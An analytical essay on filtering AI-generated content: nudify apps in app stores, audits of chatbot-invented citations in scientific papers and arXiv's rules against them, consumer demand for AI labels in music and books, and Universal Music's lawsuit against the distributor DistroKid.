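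Apple and Google removed many of the apps after the report, but several were still available when Android Authority covered it. In April, TTP searched again and found that the stores were also steering users towards such apps. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as 'Nudify' Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the apps in this second audit had 483 million downloads.

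TTP's method finds only apps that appear for its search terms, so 64 is a minimum. The count doesn't measure how many bad apps the reviewers stopped, but it does show that some got past both the software and the reviewers. One possible reason is that an AI image app does whatever its user asks, and a reviewer with a few minutes may try only harmless requests. That would excuse the original approval, but not leaving the apps up for months while they appeared in results for the most obvious search terms.

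Either store could repeat TTP's searches. An employee who spent one day a week on them at $30 an hour would cost about $12,500 a year. Some of the work would be even simpler, since TTP found that typing "AI NS" into Apple's search box brought up the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw".

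## Studies of AI errors in scientific papers and of the rules against them

Apple's reviewers have to run a program to find out whether it works, but one part of a scientific paper is easier to test because anyone can look up the works in its reference list. Chatbots have made this check worthwhile. When asked for sources, a chatbot that doesn't search for them may invent an article with a plausible title and attribute it to real specialists and a real journal. A chatbot invented ten of the books on the "Heat Index" list in the same way.

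### Invented references and copying errors

Reference lists contained mistakes long before ChatGPT. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that most of the older mistakes are careless ones, such as a wrong page number, and that a reader can still find the work. An invented reference can't be used to check the claim it supports, because the work doesn't exist. Topaz took up the subject after a chatbot that was polishing one of his own commentaries added an invented reference. He had checked the references and missed it, but the journal's editor caught it.

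Some references mix real and false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but entirely the wrong authors, all prominent in the field, and counts it as invented. An audit that looked up only titles would have passed it. The researchers' software flagged 464 suspicious references, and a cautious manual check confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented. At one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the confirmed count rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

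### Two audits of 2.5 million papers

Topaz's team published its audit in the medical journal The Lancet in May 2026. It covered papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to February 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarize the method in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. Software compared the record for that number or DOI with the printed reference. When the two differed, it searched four databases for the title. A language model then filtered out harmless differences, and people validated the results.

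The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91 percent. If that means 91 percent of the references it flagged were invented, about 360 of the 4,046 were not, which is too few to explain the increase.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked only the titles of 111 million references from four collections. Their software searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent. They then removed items that weren't academic works, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54 percent unmatched, and looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. Because some real works are missing from every index, they measured how far the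 unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT, rather than counting every unmatched title as invented.

| Collection | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central, a 10 percent sample | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

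If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

The two audits' estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of more than 25. A paper in the sample of Zhao and colleagues has about 51 references, so a rate of 0.27 percent means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the gap must come from the 28 million references without an identifier, which Topaz's team could not check. These probably include many of the invented ones, since an article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if authors now cite more real works that the indexes don't cover. The true number for medicine is probably somewhere in between. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024.

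Neither audit proves that chatbots invented the references. Topaz also blames journals that don't check references and paper mills, which sell ready-made papers to researchers who need publications. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI. This is good evidence that AI is a major cause, but it can't show whether AI invented a particular reference.

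Distributors can't solve the problem by rejecting only the worst papers. The Lancet audit found one cancer paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were invented, but Zhao and colleagues found that such papers account for little of the increase. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. Most of the affected papers look ordinary and contain one or two references that nobody checked.

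Specialists in language software also publish papers with invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one such reference. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent said they copied ready-made reference records without checking them.

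### How software checks a reference

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a typical reference checker. A language model splits each reference into title, authors, journal and year. The program then searches Semantic Scholar, which lists more than 200 million papers, for the closest matches and scores how well each field agrees. Other checkers search Crossref, the registry where publishers record their DOIs, or several databases at once. References that match closely pass, and a person should check the rest.

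The program has to compare the title and authors, because a working DOI is weak evidence that a reference is real. In the experiment reported in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o, an older model, supplied DOIs for 33 invented references. Of these DOIs, 21 were real but led to unrelated articles.

Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each reference by hand and found 33 to be invented or otherwise faulty.

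| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Programs that check for invented references have very high false positive rates, from 28 to 75 percent, compared with less than one in a thousand for the best AI detectors. If 39 of 10,000 references were invented, the rate found on arXiv, RefChecker would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 real ones. These errors occur because the programs misread PDF files and the databases have gaps. HalluCiteChecker, for instance, searches only computing and preprint databases, so it would flag a real history book as invented.

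Better engineering removes most of these errors. Zhao and colleagues had 1.54 percent of references left before they turned to Google Scholar, which is few enough for people to check. An arXiv paper has about 30 references, and arXiv received 42,000 papers in October 2026. At that rate, someone would have to look up about 19,000 references a month. If each took two minutes at $30 an hour, the work would cost about $19,000 a month, or 46 cents a paper. arXiv could avoid this cost by sending the flagged references back to the author.

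### What a reference check can establish

A reference check directly tests part of a paper's reliability, which an AI detector can't do. It catches invented sources, whether a person or a chatbot invented them, and passes a paper that a chatbot translated from Portuguese if its sources are real.

Studies of AI-written text measure how common it is, not how many errors it contains. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that language models had modified up to 22 percent of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. In November 2025, Nature reported that Pangram had run its detector on about 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, and had labelled 21 percent of them fully AI-generated. The second finding is more worrying for a distributor that relies on peer review, because a reviewer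 who has a chatbot write the review may never have read the paper.

An author may cite a real article for a claim it doesn't make, and matching the reference to a database record can't reveal this. Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools that look up papers before citing them. A checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty records. Tay warns that such tools can still misread a paper they have correctly found. Newer programs compare the claim with the full text of the cited paper, but Zhao and colleagues say reliable methods for this are still in development.

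Checking references may also be losing its value as a way to spot unreliable papers. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55 percent of ChatGPT's references were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol rarely invented any, though some others still did. That finding is compatible with the rise into early 2026, since Topaz estimates that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and not everyone uses the newest model. But as invented references become rarer, a list without any will be weaker evidence that the author read the papers on it.

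Fake references also contaminate databases such as Google Scholar, which now has entries for invented works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers consistently cited it, so their method would miss an invented work that was widely cited.

### arXiv's rules, from October 2025 to October 2026

arXiv, the largest preprint server in their study, didn't check reference lists systematically. Its moderators still rejected many of the worst papers. By August 2025, the share of invented references in rejected papers was 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless estimate that 78.8 percent of all invented references got through.

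At the end of October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles, which summarize other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the change. Moderators had previously used their own judgement about which of these papers to accept. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

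Review articles are a sensible target because they had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers in the Lancet audit, against 10.6 for other articles. Peer review often misses invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. That figure may be somewhat too high if the sample included real but unindexed works, which no reviewer would have removed.

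Since January 21, 2026, arXiv has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, Jones (2026) reported. Until then, a university email address had been enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. The data partly support him. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. By 2025, however, they were publishing about as much as the others. Many of them must therefore have posted on arXiv already, and the rule exempts anyone who has posted in the same section.

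In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the harshest measure, a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, were made-up references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to change the summary or a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. Using AI is not in itself an offence. FlowingData (2026) quotes the principle behind the rule, that each author "takes full responsibility" for all of a paper's contents.

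A moderator has to find the evidence and the section chair has to confirm it before the ban starts, according to The Next Web, and the author can appeal. In Dietterich's version, an author who returns after the one-year ban may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026) in July, saying that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in "a number of cases", depending on the offence, and usually lifts it after three accepted papers.

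Sigurðsson also said that arXiv normally holds all of a paper's authors responsible under the rule, but that a fraudster may have added a well-known name without asking. If someone in a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish that person, but may also suspend them.

Because the proof has to be visible in the text, arXiv will rarely ban a careful author by mistake, but its detection rate will also be low. The Next Web points out that the rule won't catch authors who invent data or publish fluent nonsense. It may also penalize someone who never used a chatbot but copied a fake reference from another published paper. That author also failed to check the references, but the fake one would be wrongly treated as evidence of AI use.

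In October 2026, arXiv limited everybody to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026). arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly double the number two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 requests for help to staff and moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. At 24 papers a year, the limit is far stricter than Amazon's cap on new books.

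Avasthi, a scientist who supports open publishing, objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how fast science enters the record. A researcher whose software runs experiments overnight may have more than two genuine results a month. The complaint is fair, though it affects a small group of people. The limit doesn't seem to have reduced the total number of papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives 42,000 new papers for October, about 4 percent more than in September and close to the average monthly growth over the previous two years. The limit applies to the person who submits, so an author with several colleagues can ask one of them to upload the next paper.

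### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce its ban on authors who submit AI content. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he argues that thousands of papers a year will contain invented references, and that arXiv's staff must judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, he says, authors will have little reason to change.

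Zhao and colleagues estimated 3,353 invented references on arXiv in August 2025. At two per affected paper, that is about 1,700 papers a month. If each case took half an hour, including the chair's confirmation and any appeal, arXiv would need about five full-time people, but it relies on volunteer moderators who are already overworked. Sigurðsson adds that new detection tools take a lot of work to test and soon stop being useful, because AI models change and authors adapt.

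Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban in the same article, saying that science has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. Her argument is stronger because this rule is easy for authors to obey. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free program that checks a paper in seconds on an ordinary laptop, and checking 30 references by hand takes about an hour.

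Suppose the hour spent checking is worth $50 to an author, a year without arXiv would cost the author $5,000, and one in four unchecked reference lists contains an invented work. Checking is worthwhile if arXiv catches at least one offender in 25. Richardson is right that enforcement can be too weak to matter, but on these numbers it can miss most offenders and still make checking worthwhile.

Abalkina expects the ban to affect mainly paper mills. But invented references are spread thinly across papers, which suggests that the ban will more often catch careless authors, who have the most to lose and are the easiest to deter. A mill can run the same free checker before it sells a paper.

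Nobody has yet measured the effect of arXiv's ban. Zhao and colleagues could do so by extending their monthly estimates past May 2026 and comparing arXiv with a server that has no such ban. If the estimates fell only on arXiv, that would be evidence that the ban deters people, but if they fell on both servers, better chatbots would be the more likely cause.

### Publishers' checks and retractions

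Journals have more staff per paper than arXiv, and many charge authors a fee. At The Lancet, software screens new manuscripts for duplicated text and for references it can't find in databases, and editors check again later. Deputy editor Sabine Kleinert said the journal rejects papers with inappropriate invented references even after it has begun to accept them, and may contact the author's institution if the problem is common there (林, 2026, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*). She acknowledges that the tools can't always detect the most realistic fake references, and wants publishers to agree on methods and penalties.

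Publishers already share some software. STM, their international trade association, runs an Integrity Hub that checks for signs of paper mills and for manuscripts submitted to several journals at once. No single publisher could find those duplicates, because each sees only its own submissions. Publishers need a shared system less for checking references, because the databases are public.

Checks before publication matter because correction afterwards is slow. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 percent of the papers with invented references. The team's recommendations include checking every new manuscript and rechecking published papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

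Publishers do retract individual works. Tay mentions a Springer Nature book on machine learning that the publisher withdrew because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly didn't exist. Mass retractions have mostly had another cause. Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, largely because fraudsters had manipulated peer review, and Wiley then dropped the Hindawi name. The distributor suffered a heavy loss for failing to check, but only after outside investigators had exposed the fraud.

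In May 2026, the two editors of a Taylor & Francis journal on higher education published an editorial about academic freedom with several fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). The publisher is investigating. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. An automatic check on everything a journal prints, including its editors' own work, would have flagged them.

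### STOC 2027: five papers and a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted different rules for 2027. Its papers consist mostly of proofs, so checking their references would reveal little about whether they are right. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the conference's program committee (2026) says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, every submission is public and carries its authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

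The video tests whether at least one person can answer for the paper, which neither a detector nor a declaration can show. It takes an honest author perhaps an hour. Someone could read out a chatbot's script, but doing so under their own name in front of specialists is risky.

The two previous conferences each received about 800 papers. In November 2026, the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. This increase doesn't show that the limit failed, because a limit per author doesn't cap the total. At five papers each, 333 people working alone could have submitted all 1,665. The limit restrains only those who would otherwise have submitted six or more, and nobody knows how many papers they would have added. Submissions to arXiv also nearly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, so some increase was likely whatever STOC did.

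A better test is to count how many authors on the list have exactly five papers. If far more have five than four, the limit probably held many people back, and if hardly anyone has five, it made little difference. Reviewers will have to judge separately, from the papers and the videos, whether the authors understand their proofs.

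## Surveys and sales data on whether buyers reward filtering

arXiv has no paying customers to please, but streaming services and bookshops do. If filtering won or kept enough customers, they would do it without any law to force them. In surveys, most people want labels on AI-made goods. In sales data, many people buy such goods anyway, often without knowing that AI made them.

### What listeners told Ipsos and Luminate

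Deezer (2026) published its second yearly survey of attitudes to AI music on November 17. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Eighty percent agreed that services should clearly label AI music, whether wholly AI-generated or AI-assisted. Among the 6,672 who stream music, 72 percent wanted to know when their service recommends a wholly AI-generated track.

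Deezer paid for the survey, sells detection software and was about to release a filter, so it stood to benefit from the result. According to Deezer (2025), Ipsos conducted the 2025 edition online among adults aged 18 to 65, with quotas to match each country's population. The method is reasonable, though it left out listeners over 65.

The wording of the survey questions matters more than the sample. People tend to agree with a statement, especially when agreeing is free, as it is for listeners asked about labels. In one survey, 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out wholly AI-generated music, about half the share that favoured labels. A year earlier, 45 percent wanted to filter it out, according to The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025). These answers don't show how many people would pay more for a service that filters, or leave one that doesn't.

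Respondents also want more than Deezer can deliver. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that the filter, due in December, will not cover AI-assisted tracks because they are harder to detect (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*). Forty-five percent of respondents found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track. If those uses counted as assistance, many ordinary songs would need a label, and listeners would learn little from it.

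Luminate, an American entertainment data company, found that interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025, Michigan Public reported. The share of people who were positive minus the share who were negative went from −13 to −20 percent, and the decline was steepest among young people. About a third of people were indifferent. If that share was the same in both months, the positive group shrank from about 27 to 23 percent and the negative group grew from about 40 to 43 percent. The shift is modest, and more than half of listeners are still indifferent or favourable.

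### AI tracks in people's playlists

Deezer compared another of its survey results with its own records. Of the streaming users Ipsos surveyed, 74 percent didn't think they had any wholly AI-generated music in their playlists, "but 57% of people actually do". The 57 percent figure comes from a different group, the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 and brought playlists from other services, and nobody checked the survey respondents' playlists. The new Deezer users may dislike AI music more than most, since Deezer advertises its labels, or they may have unusually large collections.

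A newcomer needed only one AI track to be counted in the 57 percent. If AI tracks were spread at random, an average of 0.84 per person would be enough for 57 percent of people to have at least one. That average is about one song in 600 if each person has 500 songs. Some flags will also be wrong. If Deezer wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-made tracks, the maximum it claims, about 5 percent of people with 500 human-made songs would have at least one wrongly flagged, as would about 18 percent of those with 2,000.

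The comparison still supports a weaker conclusion, that many people save AI-made songs without realizing that AI made them. They presumably like the songs, or at least don't mind them. AI-made acts whose makers disclosed the AI, such as Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, have also reached the Billboard charts.

### What a label does to the same work

Researchers can separate the effect of an AI label from the quality of the work by showing everyone the same picture and telling only some of them that AI made it. Apart from chance, any difference in the ratings must then come from the label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews several such experiments. People who believed that AI had made a painting liked it less and rated its beauty and worth lower. Ratings fell even when participants said they could not tell AI works from human ones. There are similar results for music and news headlines.

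*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. But people don't have to spend any money to say this or to rate a painting's worth. A better test would be to sell the same print labeled as human-made or AI-made, at randomly set prices, and count how many people buy it under each label.

A label might lower the value people place on AI work or raise the value they place on human work. *Struggle Premium* cites research by Bellaiche and colleagues in support of the view that it raises the value of human work. If they are right, a bookshop would gain more from displaying certificates for human-made books than from marking AI ones.

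### Books since ChatGPT

Amazon doesn't publish authors' AI declarations, so its sales data reflect what people buy without a label. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly releases of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon disputes growth on that scale but would not share its own figures, according to a press report quoted by FlowingData.

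Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram's AI detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books. It found almost no AI in those published before 2023, which suggests it produces few false positives. They measured popularity by the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long the book had been on sale. Books with detected AI received about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average star rating was also lower.

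Average popularity could have fallen after 2022 for reasons other than AI, such as readers moving to audiobooks. The researchers therefore compared categories in which releases had grown quickly, such as travel, with categories in which they had grown slowly. Popularity fell further in the fast-growing categories, as it would if AI were responsible. The researchers then compared books by the same author with and without AI, to separate the effect of AI from differences between authors. Between 35 and 40 percent of the popularity gap between books with and without AI remained, so most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI.

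To estimate whether buyers gained from the AI books, the researchers used a standard demand model that infers a book's appeal from its popularity. They calculated how much consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, would be lost without those books.

| Year | Share of new e-books with detected AI, by late in the year | Consumer surplus added by AI books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.4% |
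| 2024 | 45% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | Over 60% | 7.2% |

The gain for 2025 could be from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. In January 2026, before they used a detector, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the eventual gain at a quarter to a half. The latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain as modest.

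These figures suggest that a ban on AI books would leave readers somewhat worse off, while removing only the least popular ones would barely affect them. Leaving out books with fewer than about seven adjusted ratings barely changed the result. But a distributor can't know at submission which books nobody will read. The model also counts every sale as a benefit, so a foraging guide with a dangerous mistake adds to consumer surplus if enough people buy it.

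Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT now publish more books, and that their output without AI has held steady. But authors can keep publishing while earning less. Chakrabarty and colleagues matched their 14,419 self-published novels to daily sales data from a large publisher. The books with substantial AI text, a fifth of the sample, brought in 11.3 percent of revenue soon after release. These books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

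In the paper's sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison needs care because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so both figures start close to zero. Even at a constant rate of releases, the number of books on sale would have risen 13-fold by early 2026.

Comparing each year's books over their first 90 days on sale avoids this problem. By that measure, average revenue for books without AI text fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where it rose 35 percent and where AI had spread latest and least. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from human authors, but a fashion for fantasy would also produce it. The researchers call their comparisons associational. Reimers and Waldfogel, who looked at all categories and measured ratings instead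 of revenue, found that the popularity of human-made books had stayed roughly constant. It is therefore still unclear whether human authors as a whole have lost income.

### A stock-image shop that admitted labelled AI pictures

The best causal evidence comes from a large website that sells stock images to businesses and journalists. In December 2022, it announced that it would accept AI-made images if their makers labelled them. Because of legal concerns, it barred AI-made images featuring real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used the markets for branded images as a control group.

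Suppose artists had been uploading 100 pictures a month of tennis balls and 100 of Starbucks. After the change, they upload 260 and 110. Going by the Starbucks pictures, tennis ball uploads would have risen to 110 without AI images, so the estimated effect is 260 divided by 110, a rise of 136 percent. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both markets equally, such as a weak advertising season. The two kinds of market had moved together before the change. The site charges the same price for every picture, so price cuts can't explain the result.

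In the newest estimate, which Goldberg (2026) presented in May in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, uploads rose by 136 percent. Total sales were 82 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Buyers gained, but human artists lost, as sales of human-made pictures were 28 percent lower and the number of active artists working without AI fell by 29 percent. The estimated rise in sales was only 39 percent in the 2025 version, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

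The estimates would exaggerate the damage if artists switched from pictures of tennis balls to pictures of brands, because that would raise uploads in the control group. Goldberg and Lam tried a different control group and got similar results. Their measure of sales is also rough, because it records only whether each picture has ever sold.

Labels did not put these buyers off, although the site enforced them strictly. It screens uploads, suspends anyone who lies about a label and removes all their pictures. It also lets customers filter out AI images. Because every AI image needed a label, the study can't show how many more would have sold without one. A business that needs a picture of a petrol pump may also not care who made it, whereas a reader choosing a novel might care who wrote it.

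Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site where anime and manga art is free to view. After a popular image generator launched, illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool posted less. Comic artists, whose pictures must match from panel to panel, were less affected. Illustrators of characters that AI users favoured cut back most, which suggests competition from AI rather than a general loss of interest in the site.

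### When customers' wishes are enough

An optional filter costs a subscription service little. Customers pay the same fee whichever songs they play, so hiding some songs loses no sales, and Deezer already runs the detector. The Star reported that Deezer had 9.7 million subscribers in late 2025. If the filter kept one in a thousand of them from leaving, at an assumed $10 a month, it would save almost $1.2 million a year in fees. Even if Deezer kept only 30 percent after royalties, the remaining $350,000 or so would probably cover the cost of adding the setting. Deezer could test whether the filter retains subscribers by offering it to a random half of its users first and comparing how many in each half cancel.

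A shop that takes a share of each sale has less reason to filter. One AI-heavy novel in the sample of Chakrabarty and colleagues earned $643,000 in its first year. If Amazon kept 30 percent, it made about $193,000 from that book. Amazon would lose about 1 percent of its revenue from such fiction if it displayed authors' declarations of AI use, AI books lost a fifth of their sales, and half of the readers who were put off bought a human-made book instead. That loss is small, but Amazon has no obvious gain to offset it unless readers begin to leave.

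Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, has the same weakness as music streaming because it pays authors from a shared pool. The sales lead of human-made books was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles in the program.

A distributor has more to lose when its own name is on the goods. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an outside analysis found it was largely AI-generated. Hachette's loss *h* in the filtering condition included embarrassment in front of authors and bookshops.

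Customers can reward a distributor only for filtering out things they would otherwise notice. They can hear that a song is dull or read on a label that AI made it, but a distributor loses no customers over a health book whose errors nobody exposes.

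## Laws and lawsuits that make intermediaries responsible

When customers give a distributor no reason to check its goods, a court or legislature can give it one by making it pay for the bad ones. In September 2026 Universal Music Group, the world's largest record company, sued DistroKid, an aggregator that by most estimates delivers 30 to 40 percent of new music.

### An agreement that DistroKid did not sign

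The record companies had just launched a voluntary standard, the Streaming Integrity Initiative. Their worldwide trade body, IFPI, announced the agreement with Universal, Sony and other music groups on September 14, as Fielding (2026) reported in *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music Group verklagt DistroKid*, describes a five-point programme for the distributors that join. They have to verify their customers' identities and ownership of the rights to their songs, and look for AI-related risks before delivery.

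A shared standard removes a lax distributor's advantage only if that distributor adopts it. CD Baby signed, but Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, noted that some key distributors had not. DistroKid, the largest aggregator, was one of them, so an uploader whom CD Baby refused could still go there.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe, EMPIRE, Spotify, Amazon Music and more team up*, DistroKid was a founding member of Music Fights Fraud, an earlier alliance of distributors and streaming services. It may have had commercial reasons for staying out of the new effort, since The Orchard, ADA and Virgin Music, which all signed, belong to the three big record companies and compete with DistroKid for musicians.

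### What Universal alleges

Universal filed its complaint in Delaware federal court on September 15, calling DistroKid an "AI-slop pipeline", as Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'* reported. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Universal first alleges deception under a Delaware law against misleading trade practices. It says DistroKid presents its releases as authorized and human-made and claims to oppose mass-produced spam, while benefiting from the volume that spam adds. Universal stresses that the suit is not about clearly labeled AI music. It accuses DistroKid of dishonesty about who made the songs and does not argue that the songs are bad.

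As evidence, Universal names accounts that release more tracks than a musician could. "Lofi Chill" released 4,562 in twelve months, or more than twelve a day. "Chill Flow Radio" released 1,901 and "Mellow Vibes Radio" 1,615. Universal says a technical analysis found that over 97 percent of Chill Flow Radio's tracks and over 98 percent of Mellow Vibes Radio's were unedited output from Suno, an AI music generator. Detectors seem to err most often on electronic music, but no known error rate is nearly high enough to explain 97 percent.

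Universal also cites a count of 1,551 AI songs submitted to the SIQA charts in early 2026. Suno made 90.4 percent of them, and 75.8 percent came through DistroKid. This is weaker evidence, because people who openly enter an AI song in a chart are probably hobbyists looking for a cheap distributor, so the count is a poor guide to uploaders who hide their use of AI. Some press reports credit the count to IFPI, which makes it sound like a market-wide survey.

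Universal says DistroKid accounts for more than 50 percent of weekly releases at one large streaming service and delivered almost 12 million tracks in six months. That is about 66,000 a day, or roughly 37 percent of what Deezer received daily in June 2026. The usual estimate of 30 to 40 percent may therefore describe DistroKid's share of the market better than Universal's figure for a single service.

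The rest of the complaint concerns copyright. Universal says it found nearly 2,000 infringing recordings, including sped-up and slowed-down versions of its songs and long mixes with unlicensed excerpts. It attached 1,000 of them as examples. It also alleges that when YouTube, Meta or TikTok reports a conflict over a song, DistroKid sometimes gives up its claim there but keeps supplying the song to other services.

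American copyright law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the 1,000 examples could cost DistroKid between $750,000 and $150 million. The minimum for one song equals thirty years of a customer's fees at $24.99 a year. If the owner always sues, these damages raise the distributor's loss *h* in the filtering condition from almost nothing to at least $750 per infringing song. A 50-cent check that catches 90 percent of infringing songs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would then pay for itself if at least one song in about 1,200 infringed.

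Such damages also make inaccurate checks worthwhile, because the distributor loses only $5 on each good song it refuses. A check that wrongly refused half of all good songs would save the distributor money if more than about one song in 225 infringed.

### The removals of October

Smith (2026) reports in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* that DistroKid got more time to answer the complaint and began pulling tracks from streaming services. Artists soon complained that DistroKid was removing music they had made themselves.

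Josh Sahunta, a singer-songwriter in Nashville, learned from a friend that his 2022 album *Mellowdrama* had disappeared from Spotify. DistroKid had also frozen his royalties. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that customer support eventually cited copyright infringement without telling him what he had copied or who had complained.

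A musician called McGwire had six songs removed. DistroKid attributed one removal to an uncleared sample, but McGwire says the song he supposedly sampled came out two years after his own. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, adds reports from artists who lost acoustic recordings without samples, century-old recordings out of copyright, and cover versions they were paying to license through DistroKid. A singer who records her own cover has to pay the songwriter but needs no permission from the owner of an earlier recording, unless she reuses part of it.

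Most of this comes from the artists' own accounts. McGwire's sample is the easiest to check because both release dates are public. If he has them right, the claim against that song was wrong. The later song may have copied his, or both may have used the same stock loop.

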